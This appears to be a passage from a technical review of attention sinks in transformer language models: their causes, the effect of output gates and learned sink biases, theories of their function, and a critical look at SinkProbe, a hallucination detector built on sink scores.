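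A head computes the sink's key from a nearly constant vector, so the key is almost the same in every text. In heads with a sink, most queries point toward that key. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B was shorter than other keys, so its high scores came from the small angle between key and query.

If a sink's key is nearly fixed, its attention weight depends on the current query and the other tokens' scores. Suppose the sink has a score of 5 and 100 other tokens have scores of 0. The sink's weight is then exp(5) / (exp(5) + 100), or 0.60. If one of those tokens matches the query with a score of 6, the sink's weight drops to 0.23. The grounding hypothesis would predict this drop when a head attends to useful information in the source. But adding 300 irrelevant tokens with scores of 0 to the original 100 also lowers the weight, to 0.27. A low sink weight can therefore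 result from either a good match or a long text.

### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

Standard models produce a sink through the steps above. To test whether each step is necessary, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time.

| Version | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
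|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Each coordinate squashed separately instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Fixed gate on each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Gate on each head that depends on the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss computed only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

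Extra normalization cut the largest activation by 86% but barely changed the sink rate. Squashing each coordinate separately, which cannot turn one huge coordinate into a near-constant vector, reduced the activations even more and produced the highest sink rate in the table. In the last row, the activations were ten times as large as usual, but the sink rate was much lower. Massive activations are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sinks. The early feed-forward block is not essential either, since a model with attention in place of every feed-forward block still had a sink rate of 73.9%.

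The dimension of each head mattered more. With the total dimension across heads held constant, 512 heads of dimension 8 gave a sink rate of 11.0%, while 32 heads of dimension 128 gave 46.0%. Sun and colleagues explain that in a larger space, the sink's key can lie far from ordinary keys, so its attention scores can be much higher than theirs.

When the training loss covered only positions from 2,048 to 6,144, the sink rate fell to 5.8%, with a perplexity of 10.0. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help a model predict from nearby text, because attention on the first token reduces the attention available for distant tokens. Shortening the maximum context to 256 tokens did not have the same effect, as the sink rate was still 42.1%. However, a model trained only on late positions has never learned to predict near the start of a text, so a low sink rate in short texts could partly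 reflect unfamiliar conditions.

### Different causes in GPT-2, Llama and Pythia

GPT-2 arrives at a sink by another route. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced it in GPT-2 small, which has learned position vectors like GPT2-XL and also adds a constant vector, the query bias, to every query. Writing b for the query bias of one head, every score for token j includes the term

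b · k(j)

which is the same whichever token is attending. The first layer's feed-forward block transforms the first position vector so that three coordinates become extremely large. The key weights convert those coordinates into a key that points in much the same direction as b, so the first token gets a higher score from every token after it.

Ran-Milo and colleagues edited each part of this circuit on 300 texts of 40 tokens, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention to the first token from tokens in the second half of each text.

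| Edit to GPT-2 small | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's word vector set to zero | 0.561 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| Key weights for the three massive coordinates set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 |

The sink depends on the position vector, not the word, as in GPT2-XL. Llama models have strong sinks even though they lack the query biases and learned position vectors that this circuit needs. The circuit also does not fully explain the sink in GPT-2, because 45% of the original attention remained after the query biases were removed.

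In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) made the same edit in three models, holding the three coordinates with the largest activations at zero or at their typical value throughout the network. Attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B, but went from 0.547 to 0.550 in GPT-2 and rose from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia-410m, a small research model. In Llama-3-8B, attention to the immediately preceding token hardly changed.

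This comparison used only eight texts. The edit also more than doubled the prediction loss in all three models, whereas holding random coordinates fixed raised it only slightly. The collapse in Llama still looks specific to the sink, because a general breakdown of attention should also have disturbed attention to the preceding token.

The two GPT-2 results seem to conflict, since Li identified the same three coordinates as Ran-Milo and colleagues, but only the latter weakened the sink by targeting them. However, they made different edits. Ran-Milo and colleagues set key weights to zero, which leaves the huge coordinates in the vector, where they still dominate the normalization and shrink everything else. Li held the coordinates themselves at a small value, which makes the rest of the vector relatively larger after normalization, and the rest may still carry enough information about position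 to attract attention. Neither study tested this explanation. Massive activations appear to be necessary for the sink in Llama-3-8B as trained, but not in GPT-2 or Pythia. A Llama-style model can still learn a sink without them if its normalization is different.

### Output gates

Two recent changes to model design give heads a direct way of adding little or nothing. The first is an output gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output after the softmax:

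gated output(i) = g(i) × output(i), with g(i) = sigmoid(w · x(i))

Here x(i) is the normalized vector of the current token and w is a learned vector. If g(i) is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. A gate can also apply a separate factor to each coordinate of the output.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants in models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters. Adding a gate reduced average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. In the 15-billion-parameter model, a gate on each coordinate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. A single factor per head lowered it to 5.792 with only 1.6 million extra parameters.

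To greatly reduce sinks, a gate has to respond to the current text. In the 7-billion-parameter models that Sun and colleagues trained, the sink rate was 41.3% with a fixed gate on each head, 31.1% with a gate computed only from the token's original word vector, before any context had entered it, and 6.4% with a gate computed from the token's current vector. These results support the view that a sink serves as a makeshift gate. They also explain why the sum-to-one rule alone does not produce sinks. Attention weights in gated models still sum to one, but the gate lets a head add little without a sink.

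The gating paper came mostly from researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team. Its experiments establish the effect in research models but do not show whether a particular Qwen release has a gate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* presents a plan for separating the effect of gating in the open-weight model Kimi K3 from that of a hybrid design in which three quarters of the layers use linear attention. The plan's description of the model comes from outside the developer and does not replace the developer's own account.

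### Learned sink biases

Reports from developers give firmer evidence of the second change, a learned sink bias. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head in these two open-weight models has a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax, which allows it to attend to no token. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same design in MiMo-V2-Flash and credits gpt-oss for it. With b now standing for the learned bias, a single number for each head, the attention weight becomes

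A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / (exp(b) + exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, i)))

The weights on the actual tokens now sum to less than 1. The remainder goes to the bias, which has no value vector and so adds nothing to the output. This resembles the key bias in the small models of Gu and colleagues, except that the score of a key bias depends on the query, while b is the same for every query.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that such a bias is mathematically the same as a gate. Let Z be the sum of the exponentials of all the token scores. Then each weight equals the ordinary softmax weight multiplied by

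g = Z / (Z + exp(b)) = sigmoid(log Z − b)

Suppose b is 2 and four tokens all have scores of 0. Z is 4, so g is about 0.35 and each token's weight falls from 0.25 to 0.09. If one token instead has a score of 5, Z is about 151 and g rises to 0.95. The head therefore stays mostly closed unless a token matches. Many weak matches can also open it together, as with the ordinary sink, because Z grows with the number of tokens.

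### What a sink score measures in these models

In a model with a learned sink bias, the first token's sink score can miss most of the sink attention because the bias absorbs it. In the small models with key biases, the first token's sink rate was zero, while 73.3% of heads had a sink on the bias. In gpt-oss, the nearest equivalent to the usual sink score is 1 − g, the share of attention that the bias absorbs. Software that rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1 removes this quantity. The result is the ordinary softmax weights, which can look the same whether the bias absorbs almost none of a head's attention or almost all of it. Comparing sink scores between gpt-oss and Llama therefore requires knowing how the software handled the bias.

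Linear-attention layers do not produce a set of weights over tokens, so a sink score is undefined for them. The test plan for Kimi K3 therefore calls for measuring sinks only in the model's 24 global-attention layers and reporting each layer separately. Otherwise, readers could mistake a low average for a result about the whole model when it covers only a small part.

Output gates affect the interpretation most. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that its own gate leaves the softmax and its normalization unchanged and only changes how strongly each head contributes. A sink score is still well defined, but it no longer shows whether the head is active. In the Google example, a head could give 0.9 of its attention to the passage with the false year and have a gate of 0.01. Its first-token score would be low, yet the passage would contribute almost nothing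 through that head. Detecting neglect of the source in such a model would require measuring the gate as well as the attention.

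## Theories of what sinks do, and tests of them

The experiments on why sinks form do not establish what a trained model gains from them. Researchers have proposed that sinks stop tokens from blending into one another, that they let an attention head do nothing, and that they distribute shared information. These proposals have different implications for what happens to the source when attention moves to a sink.

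### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Because a head's output is an average of values from several tokens, repeated attention tends to make the tokens' vectors alike. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring dollops of paint until they become a single color. The problem is well known from graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly averages information from its neighbors. Barbero and colleagues argue that deep transformers are also prone to this problem, which they call over-mixing, and that they learn to use sinks to limit it.

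Their argument starts from a measure of sensitivity, namely how much the final vector of token j changes when the initial vector of token i changes slightly. For a model with L layers they prove that

sensitivity of j to i ≤ C^L × sum over all paths of a(j, k(L−1)) × … × a(k(2), k(1)) × a(k(1), i)

A path is a route information can take from token i to token j, one step per layer, through intermediate tokens k(1), k(2) and so on. Each factor a is the attention weight for one step, summed over heads. It includes an extra term when a token passes information to itself, because the residual stream carries the token's vector forward. The constant C depends on the model's weights but not on its attention pattern.

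A model with one head, two layers and three tokens shows how a sink changes this sum. Information can move from token 2 to token 3 by two paths. Token 3 can attend to token 2 in the first layer and carry the information through the second, or token 2 can carry it through the first layer and token 3 can attend to token 2 in the second. With one head, the factor for carrying information through a layer is 1 plus the token's attention weight on itself. If each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the sum is 1/3 × 4/3 + 3/2 × 1/3, or 0.94. Now suppose token 1 is a sink that receives 0.9 of the attention from each of tokens 2 and 3, while token 2 gives itself the remaining 0.1 and token 3 gives 0.05 each to token 2 and itself. The sum falls to 0.05 × 1.05 + 1.1 × 0.05, or 0.11.

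The causal mask makes the first token a convenient sink. The first token cannot attend to token 2, so no path from token 2 runs through it, and attention to the first token adds nothing to the sum over paths from token 2.

The bound has two limitations that matter for grounding. It is only an upper bound, so a large sum does not show that token j depends on token i. Barbero and colleagues also treat the attention weights as fixed to keep the proof simple, but in a real model, changing a word in the source can change where later tokens attend.

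One test of this idea in Gemma 7B changed "greatest" to "best" in a short biography of Shakespeare, keeping the number of tokens the same. It compared the model's internal vectors for the two versions, with and without the usual marker at the start of the text. Without the marker, the change spread much further and the attention patterns became smoother. On a series of addition problems, the final vectors also stayed further apart when the marker was present, and the difference grew as the sums got longer.

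Removing the marker may also impair the model more generally, however. Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters, including some that always had the marker in first place during training. Deleting the marker from these models' input after training eliminated the sink but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its marker in a similar way, some of the extra spread occurs because the model no longer works properly. The Shakespeare test also used only one pair of texts.

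Their training experiments add some support. Small models trained on 128-token texts developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed strong ones, as expected if longer texts make over-mixing worse. But the larger models that Sun and colleagues trained on short texts still developed sinks, so short training texts do not reliably prevent them.

Li also tested the damping effect by comparing each head's attention pattern with shuffled copies, which keep each token's set of weights but assign them to random visible tokens. Each pattern was scored by how large the differences between tokens can temporarily become when the pattern is applied repeatedly. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, 86% of heads scored significantly below their shuffled copies, as did 99.7% in Llama-3-8B. Holding Llama's three massive coordinates fixed, which removes most of its sink, raised the typical score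 from 1.4 to 7.4. This is good evidence that sink patterns damp mixing, although the score doesn't include the effect of the value vectors.

The Shakespeare test resembles changing the year in the Google passage, but it measures general responsiveness, which is different from grounding. When the year in the passage changes, a grounded model should change its answer about the year, while most of its other representations should stay much the same. Gemma reacts more to every word without its marker, but this doesn't show that it uses the passage better, or that a stronger sink makes a model less responsive to its source.

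### No-op and broadcast sinks

A sink can prevent mixing even when its value vector is not close to zero, because adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues prove this in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) and distinguish two kinds of sink that look identical in an attention map. A no-op sink has a value vector close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary size, so the head adds much the same content to many tokens.

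For the no-op sink they derive a limit on the value norm. Suppose that a set of tokens each give the sink at least 1 − ε of their attention, that the head's output at those tokens is no longer than δ, and that no value vector is longer than V. Then

value norm of the sink ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

The other tokens share at most ε of the attention, so together they contribute a vector no longer than εV. If the total output is no longer than δ, the sink's contribution is at most δ + εV long. Dividing by the sink's smallest possible weight, 1 − ε, gives the limit on the length of its value vector. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and V = 1, the limit is 0.15 / 0.9, or about 0.17. So if a head gives 90% of its attention to a sink and still adds very little, the sink's value vector must be short.

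The limit is much less informative for weaker sinks. If the sink receives only 0.3 of the attention, the usual threshold for counting a token as a sink, ε is 0.7 and the limit rises to 2.5. No value vector in this example is longer than 1, so a limit of 2.5 rules out nothing. With these numbers, the formula is informative only if the sink receives more than about 0.53 of the attention. Below that, the head's output can be small for other reasons, for instance because the remaining values cancel the sink's.

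A broadcast sink instead gives the head's outputs a low rank. If nearly all attention goes to one token, the outputs at different positions are all close to multiples of that token's value vector. A matrix with these outputs as its rows has a rank close to 1, meaning that the rows vary along a single direction. Low-rank outputs could also be negligible, so Fesser and colleagues use rank and value norm together to identify a broadcast sink.

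They first trained small models on artificial tasks that each required one of the two mechanisms. In the no-op task, a single head had to leave some tokens unchanged and update the rest. The head gave the sink 99.3% of its attention at tokens that needed no update and 1.2% at the others. After the head's output projection, the sink's value norm was 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens. In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to find one token in each sequence and add a transformed version of it to every position.

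Fesser and colleagues then changed either the sink's value or the attention it received. The table gives the resulting mean squared errors, which are comparable only within a column. For the broadcast task, they made the change in the second layer.

| Change | Error, no-op task | Error, broadcast task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Sink value set to zero | 0.019 | 3.073 |
| Sink value from another sequence | 0.019 | 1.949 |
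| Ordinary value from another sequence | 0.500 | 2.013 |
| Attention to the sink removed | 0.144 | 2.269 |

In the no-op task, setting the sink's value to zero made no difference because it was already almost zero. Removing attention to the sink did harm, because the head then had to mix in ordinary values. In the broadcast task, the sink's value carried specific content. Replacing it with the sink value from another sequence brought the model's output close to what would be correct for that sequence's sink content, with an error of 0.230 instead of 1.914.

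Their tests on larger pretrained models all used vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. In DINOv2 Giant, sinks in early and middle layers mostly had value norms less than 0.2 times those of other tokens. In deeper layers, another group of sinks had ordinary value norms and outputs of rank close to 1. Setting the values of the first group to zero barely changed the final patch representations, but doing the same to the second group changed them substantially.

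But replacing a broadcast sink's value with that of the corresponding sink from a different image had a much smaller effect. Much of what these sinks add is therefore the same for every image, and an ordinary value norm does not show that a sink summarizes its input. These results do not carry over directly to the first token of a language model, because vision transformers have no causal mask and a sink there can collect information from the whole image.

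### Testing the no-op account with other designs

If heads use a sink because softmax gives them no direct way to do nothing, giving them another way should make the sink unnecessary. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tests this with a task in which a head must act only at a trigger token. A single-layer softmax model gave almost all its attention to the first token at every non-trigger position. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights can be exactly zero and need not sum to 1, solved the task about as well with almost no attention on the first token. The title's claim of necessity applies to softmax attention on this kind of task. Sun and colleagues showed that language models can do without strong sinks if they are designed or trained differently.

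Adding a gate does not guarantee that a model will use it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* found that in small models, average attention to the sink was 0.316 without a gate and 0.261 with one, but three training runs without the gate ranged from 0.089 to 0.455. The paper calls the comparison inconclusive. The gates had not learned to close, so the heads kept producing output everywhere and the sink was still useful.

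Even a gate that works may change the kind of sink instead of eliminating sinks. Fesser and colleagues trained vision transformers with and without gates and counted the sinks of each kind per image. With gates, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 to zero, while broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. They trained only one model of each type, and under a stricter definition the ungated model already had almost no no-op sinks. Broadcast sinks still rose under that definition, from 0.02 to 1.56. If language models respond similarly, a sink score in a gated model would mostly reflect broadcast sinks, which add content.

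### Sinks and compressed representations

In many models, the tokens' vectors also appear highly compressed in the layers with strong sinks. Researchers call this compression in the middle of the network a compression valley. One could take it as a sign that the model discards information about its input in those layers, which would be another link between sinks and lost grounding.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured compression by how evenly the squared lengths of the vectors are spread over different directions. If p(1), p(2) and so on are the shares that belong to each direction, then

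entropy = −(p(1) log p(1) + p(2) log p(2) + …)

Low entropy means that a few directions account for almost all of the token vectors' total squared length. Massive activations on the first token provably force the entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the total squared length of all the others. The largest share for any one direction is then at least M / (M + R). If the first vector has length 1,000 and 99 others have length 1, that share is at least 1,000,000 / 1,000,099, or more than 99.99%.

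Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the connection by editing LLaMA3 8B. When they removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The sink rate, normally between 85% and 100% across layers, was zero.

The example also shows why this kind of compression is weak evidence of lost information. One enormous vector outweighs the other 99, so the entropy is near zero however varied those 99 are. On question-answering and sentence-classification datasets, classifiers trained on each layer's vectors were most accurate between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where compression is strongest. Information about the text is evidently still in those layers and easy to extract, although this does not show that the model uses it in its answer.

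### The argument from sinks to lost grounding

Su and colleagues describe sinks as attention misallocated to uninformative tokens and list hallucination among the problems that sinks make worse. To get from there to the claim that a high sink score signals neglect of the source, one needs three premises:

- Attention that goes to the sink is attention that the source does not get.
- The attention weight on the source measures how much the head uses it.
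- A head that attends to the sink would otherwise have read the source.

Each of these holds in some heads but not in others. Three situations are useful tests: a no-op head with nothing to contribute, source content that earlier layers have already copied into other tokens, and a sink that carries a summary of the prompt.

### Does the sink take attention from the source?

In a standard softmax head the weights sum to 1, so weight on a sink outside the source passage is unavailable to the passage. But the sink's weight can rise without the passage's weight falling, because other tokens can lose weight instead. Suppose a head gives 0.70 of its attention to the sink, 0.10 to the passage and 0.20 to the answer so far. If these weights change to 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, the sink and the passage both gain weight while the answer loses it. A no-op head may also shift attention to its sink from the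 question or from recent words without ever having attended to the passage.

The premise also holds only if the source's information is found solely at the source's own tokens. If an early layer has copied the year from the Google passage into the last token of the question, a later head can retrieve the year without attending to the passage. We can then infer little from a higher sink weight unless we know which tokens hold the information.

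If a sink summarized the prompt, the argument would reverse, because attending to the sink would be a way of using the source. The first token in a language model with a causal mask cannot summarize the prompt, because it cannot attend to later tokens. Sinks on later full stops or newlines can collect information from the text before them. Wong and colleagues found that secondary sinks differ in kind from the first-token sink, but left open how they affect the generated text. The replacement test from vision transformers could be applied here by giving such a sink the value it has under a different passage. If the answer changes to match that passage, the sink carries content from the source.

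### Does attention weight measure use?

A token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight times its value vector. If a passage token has a weight of 0.1 and a value norm of 5, its contribution has length 0.5. A sink with a weight of 0.8 and a value norm of 0.1 contributes only 0.08. The passage token contributes more even though the sink gets eight times as much attention. A hallucination detector based on sink scores would therefore be easier to interpret if it also recorded value norms.

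Researchers disputed whether attention weights show what a model relies on before anyone used the term "attention sink". Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined models built on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and carries information forward. A single attention layer combined the LSTM's output vectors. They compared each word's attention weight with two other estimates of its importance: how strongly the output responded to a small change in the word, and how much it changed when they removed the word.

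The rankings agreed only loosely. Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On questions about CNN news articles, their closest task to answering from a supplied passage, τ averaged 0.20 for small changes and 0.16 for removal. They also found very different attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, shifting attention to entirely different words had essentially no effect on the output.

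Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They pointed out that a trained part of the model computes the original weights, whereas Jain and Wallace searched for substitutes separately for each text. The model reduces each review, which averages 179 tokens, to a single score, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result. The original weights can still be a valid explanation, even if they are not the only one.

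Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments support a middle position, that learned attention carries information about which words matter but ranks them only roughly. On a news classification task, giving every word equal weight reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model hardly needed attention there, so its weights could not explain much. Attention mattered more on hospital records of patients with and without diabetes. When a simpler model that processes each word in isolation was given the learned weights, its F1 was 0.753, compared with 0.404 with equal weights. Weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions gave only 0.503.

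One likely cause of the mismatch is that an LSTM blends neighboring words into each vector before attention is applied, so a weight on one position can reflect the content of another. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ for small changes rose from 0.20 to 0.48 on the CNN questions, and from 0.17 to 0.84 on a task that requires combining two facts.

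Transformers blend tokens in every layer, so the same problem should affect every layer after the first. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that attention is spread broadly in about the first fifth of the network, and that sinks dominate once massive activations appear. Much copying may have happened by then. Suppose a question token gives 0.6 of its attention to the year in the passage in one layer, and the answer position gives 0.5 of its attention to that question token in the next. Even if the answer position has no direct attention to the passage in either layer, the path through the question token contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to the sum in the sensitivity bound.

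Li found that some summaries of a single head's attention identified heads that pass information between positions, but none predicted how much the model depended on a particular head. This suggests that a better summary of a single head's attention would not predict that dependence either.

### Would the head otherwise have read the source?

A head can attend to its sink because the input contains nothing for it to act on. Li observed this in induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. On ordinary text, strong induction heads in GPT-2 put between 0.79 and 0.97 of their attention on the first token. Li then tested them on sequences of random tokens that repeat halfway through. In the first half, the heads still attended to the first token, because there was no earlier occurrence to find. In the second half, between 0.84 and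 0.93 of their attention went to the matching position. The high sink weight in the first half was correct behavior, like that of the apostrophe head on words without apostrophes.

Removing the sink does not make a head attend to something useful. In the no-op task, the head without its sink spread its attention over values it should have ignored. In an actual model, some of those values might belong to the source passage, in which case attention to the passage would increase while the computation got worse.

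The head-removal experiments of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues show how common heads that contribute little are, but they mainly used MMLU, whose questions mostly test knowledge from training. A head that reads supplied documents could contribute little on MMLU and still be essential when the prompt includes a source.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues similarly found that sink strength in the middle and late layers varied between prompts in a sample of 20,000 educational web pages, while mixing in the early layers hardly changed. They did not ask the model any questions about these pages, so the variation cannot have come from a failure to answer from a source.

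The premise is most plausible for a head that normally retrieves the relevant part of the passage. If an induction head attends to "2001" in the Google passage when the model correctly answers "2001", but attends to its sink when the model answers "1998", the shift could well be part of the failure. One could test this by inserting the head's output from the first case into the second and checking whether the answer changes to "2001". If it does not, other heads or earlier layers may already have supplied "2001", and the model may not have used it at a later stage.

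## Detectors trained on sink scores

A head that gives most of its attention to a sink may have failed to retrieve something, or it may have nothing to do, and its sink score can be the same in both cases. The scores of many heads together might still separate right answers from wrong ones. Binkowski and colleagues tested this with SinkProbe, a classifier that uses only sink scores, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their results are the most direct evidence that sink scores carry information about errors. It is much less clear whether these errors are related to neglect of a source.

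### How SinkProbe works

After the model finishes answering, SinkProbe takes the attention weights for the whole text, including both prompt and answer. For each head, it computes every token's sink score and keeps the k highest scores in descending order. It discards the tokens' identities and positions. In the four-token example from the introduction, the scores were 0.85, 0.083, 0.125 and 0.10, so with k = 2 the head contributes 0.85 and 0.125.

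SinkProbe then joins the scores from all heads in all layers into one list. Llama3.2-3B has 672 heads, so k = 10 gives 6,720 features. A logistic regression turns them into a probability:

P(wrong answer) = sigmoid(b + β(1) z(1) + β(2) z(2) + …)

Here each z is a retained sink score, each β is its learned coefficient, and b is a constant. A positive coefficient means a higher score increases the predicted risk if the other scores stay the same.

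Binkowski and colleagues used four chat models from 2024, with 3 to 12 billion parameters: Llama3.2-3B, Phi3.5, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. The models answered questions from seven datasets. TriviaQA and NQ-Open test factual knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, HaluEvalQA is a hallucination benchmark, and SQuADv2 comes from reading-comprehension research. GSM8K and UMWP consist of math word problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labeled the answers by comparing them with reference answers, except on GSM8K, where a program checked the results. The researchers also inspected a random sample of GPT-4.1's labels by hand.

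They excluded answers that were too long or that GPT-4.1 could not verify, such as those that gave no explicit answer. This removed about 25% of Llama3.1-8B's answers on HaluEvalQA but only 0.3% of Mistral-Nemo's. The results for some models therefore leave out many evasive answers that a detector would encounter in practice.

They used five-fold cross-validation to test the probe on answers it had not seen. They divided the answers into five parts, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. The reported AUROC is the average over the five tests.

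### Small margins over other detectors

SinkProbe had AUROCs from 0.757 to 0.896 across the 28 model-dataset pairs. It ranked first on 23 of them, ahead of six other detectors that also use only attention weights. The table shows some of the closest and most one-sided comparisons, with standard deviations across the five folds.

| Dataset | Model | SinkProbe | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
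| NQ-Open | Phi3.5 | 0.821 ± 0.011 | 0.820 ± 0.020 |
| HaluEvalQA | Llama3.1-8B | 0.890 ± 0.005 | 0.881 ± 0.005 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama3.2-3B | 0.785 ± 0.059 | 0.771 ± 0.048 |
| UMWP | Llama3.1-8B | 0.879 ± 0.009 | 0.838 ± 0.017 |
| UMWP | Llama3.2-3B | 0.757 ± 0.017 | 0.809 ± 0.017 |

SinkProbe's largest win (fourth row) and largest loss (last row) were on the same dataset. The median margin across its 23 wins was only about 0.009, and in at least 15 of them the margin was smaller than the standard deviation of SinkProbe's score across folds.

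SinkProbe's wins could still reflect a real advantage. All the detectors used the same folds, so SinkProbe could have been slightly ahead in every fold even if all the scores rose and fell together. Binkowski and colleagues do not report the fold-by-fold differences that would settle this. SinkProbe is unlikely to have come first in 23 of 28 pairings against six competitors by chance, although the pairings are not independent because they share models and questions.

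Part of the advantage may come from the choice of k. Binkowski and colleagues tried nine values between 1 and 100 and reported the best result for each pairing, apparently without holding out data to choose k. If nine settings were equally good and their estimates varied independently, the best estimate would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The nine estimates here come from the same answers and folds, so the bias should be smaller, but the typical margin is also small. They chose k the same way for two of the competing detectors, and the others had no such setting.

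The basic finding still holds, since an AUROC of 0.8 is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the comparison covers only one family of detectors. It omits the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, probes on its internal vectors, and methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree. SinkProbe may summarize attention well without adding anything to these simpler or more established signals.

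### Which scores the probe uses

To find out which scores matter, Binkowski and colleagues trained another version of the regression with an ℓ1 penalty, which grows with the total size of its coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero. They kept ten scores per head and analyzed two models on four datasets.

| Dataset | Llama3.2-3B, of 6,720 features | Mistral-Nemo, of 12,800 features |
|---|---|---|
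| TruthfulQA | 58 | 110 |
| GSM8K | 38 | 82 |
| NQ-Open | 204 | 510 |
| UMWP | 228 | 177 |

The probe kept between about 1% and 4% of the features, which Binkowski and colleagues take as evidence of a relatively localized signal. However, when several heads carry nearly the same information, an ℓ1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, so the dropped heads may still be informative. The number of features kept also depends on the amount of data. The probe kept the fewest features on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, the two smallest of the four datasets, and the software used here gives the penalty less weight as the number of examples grows. SHAP, a second measure of importance, spread the importance over more features, although its top-ranked ones largely overlapped with those from the ℓ1 version.

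The informative scores came from many layers, but mostly the middle and final ones. This fits measurements of trained models, in which sinks are usually weak in the earliest layers and vary in strength in later layers.

The highest score in each head almost always belonged to a token in the prompt, usually the marker at the start of the text. The second-highest score also belonged mostly to prompt tokens. From the third rank on, the scores came increasingly from the answer, especially on GSM8K, where the answers are worked solutions. The first-ranked scores alone predicted errors, but accuracy improved markedly as k rose from 2 to 5. A probe limited to the first-token sink would therefore miss some of the signal.

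Performance was close to its best with fewer than ten scores per head, but 100 scores per head (k = 100) gave the highest result in 14 of the 28 pairings. For Llama3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, k = 100 produced 102,400 features for only 723 answers. Logistic regression can handle such data because its default settings penalize large coefficients, but the AUROC of 0.778 varied considerably across folds, with a standard deviation of 0.042.

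### Whether the lower-ranked tokens are sinks

Gu and colleagues designed the sink score to detect a sink at a given position, usually the first. SinkProbe uses the same formula to rank every token in the text. Used this way, the formula can give high scores to tokens that are not sinks. As in the four-token example, the last token's score is its attention weight on itself, and the second-to-last token's score averages only two weights.

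Suppose that in a text of 100 tokens, every token after the first gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token and 0.3 to itself.

| Token | Weights averaged | Sink score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.703 |
| 50 | 51 | 0.006 |
| 98 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.30 |

Only the first token is a sink. Tokens 98, 99 and 100 receive no attention from any other token, but they have the next three highest scores. With k = 4, three of this head's four features would measure how strongly tokens at the end of the answer attend to themselves. The highest score would come from the prompt and the other three from the answer, which resembles the pattern Binkowski and colleagues found.

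Actual attention heads are less regular, and some of the lower-ranked tokens are probably real sinks. In both right and wrong answers, the most frequent top-ranked tokens were special markers, spaces, punctuation and simple answer-format markers. Full stops and newlines are known to become sinks in some models. But answers also tend to end with punctuation or a closing marker, so these tokens may score highly only because they are near the end.

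The word "sink" is hard to defend when k = 100. In a text only slightly longer than 100 tokens, the top 100 scores cover nearly every token, so they describe how a head distributes its attention over the whole text, including ordinary words. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, an earlier paper from the same group, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) note that their similar detector needs a text of at least k tokens, and that some of their prompts produced texts of fewer than 100.

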